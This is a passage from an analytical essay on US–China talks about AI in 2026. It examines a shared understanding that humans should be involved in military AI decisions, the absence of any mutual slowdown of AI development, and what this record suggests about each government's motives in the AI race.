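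The rule that humans be involved in military AI decisions would slow decisions in battle but not the development of AI. Bessent made this distinction himself. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". About the AI race, he told CNBC, "We must stay ahead."

Trump's remarks came closer to describing a limit on development. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him as saying that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He gave no terms, and he ruled out any regulation that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He had been reluctant to add guardrails in September, so his comments were a change, but they did not commit either country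 to any delay.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance it, but the accounts in The Straits Times, VOA and Frudd's article describe no separate session. The leaders planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the record rules out

China has been willing to discuss AI's dangers with the United States, even without relief from American export controls. The September talks went ahead with the controls in place and off the agenda. The record does not show that diplomacy has begun to restrain the race. By late November 2026, neither government had reported a commitment to train smaller models, delay a release or stop any line of research.

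An indifferent racer could have agreed to everything in the record because none of it required China to slow down. A conditional racer would have agreed to the same measures while waiting for an offer that addressed American power as well as accidents. A dominance seeker would have lost nothing by talking, although it would have missed a chance in September to encourage American companies to slow down.

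China made no offer of its own, which is the best evidence in the record against the view that it is a conditional racer. A government that badly wanted mutual limits could have proposed a ceiling on training runs and invited Washington to discuss inspections. Beijing may have stayed silent because it thought a proposal was hopeless while Trump was promising to stay ahead, or because it hoped to catch up first. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any cooperation. He thought the September results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve under their present relationship.

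American unwillingness to slow down explains the record of the talks about as well as any theory of Chinese motives. Bessent had warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the race, and an administration that believes this has little reason to offer to limit its own AI labs. Without such an offer, China would have had no deal to accept, even if its leaders badly wanted restraint.

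The United States would have just as much trouble passing the same test if an analyst in Beijing applied it. Washington proposed a hotline, kept chip controls out of the discussion and then tightened them three days before a summit. Its officials valued the talks for what they revealed about China and said publicly that they intended to stay ahead. A security seeker that feared China might do all this, but the analyst could easily conclude that the United States was using the talks to protect its dominance.
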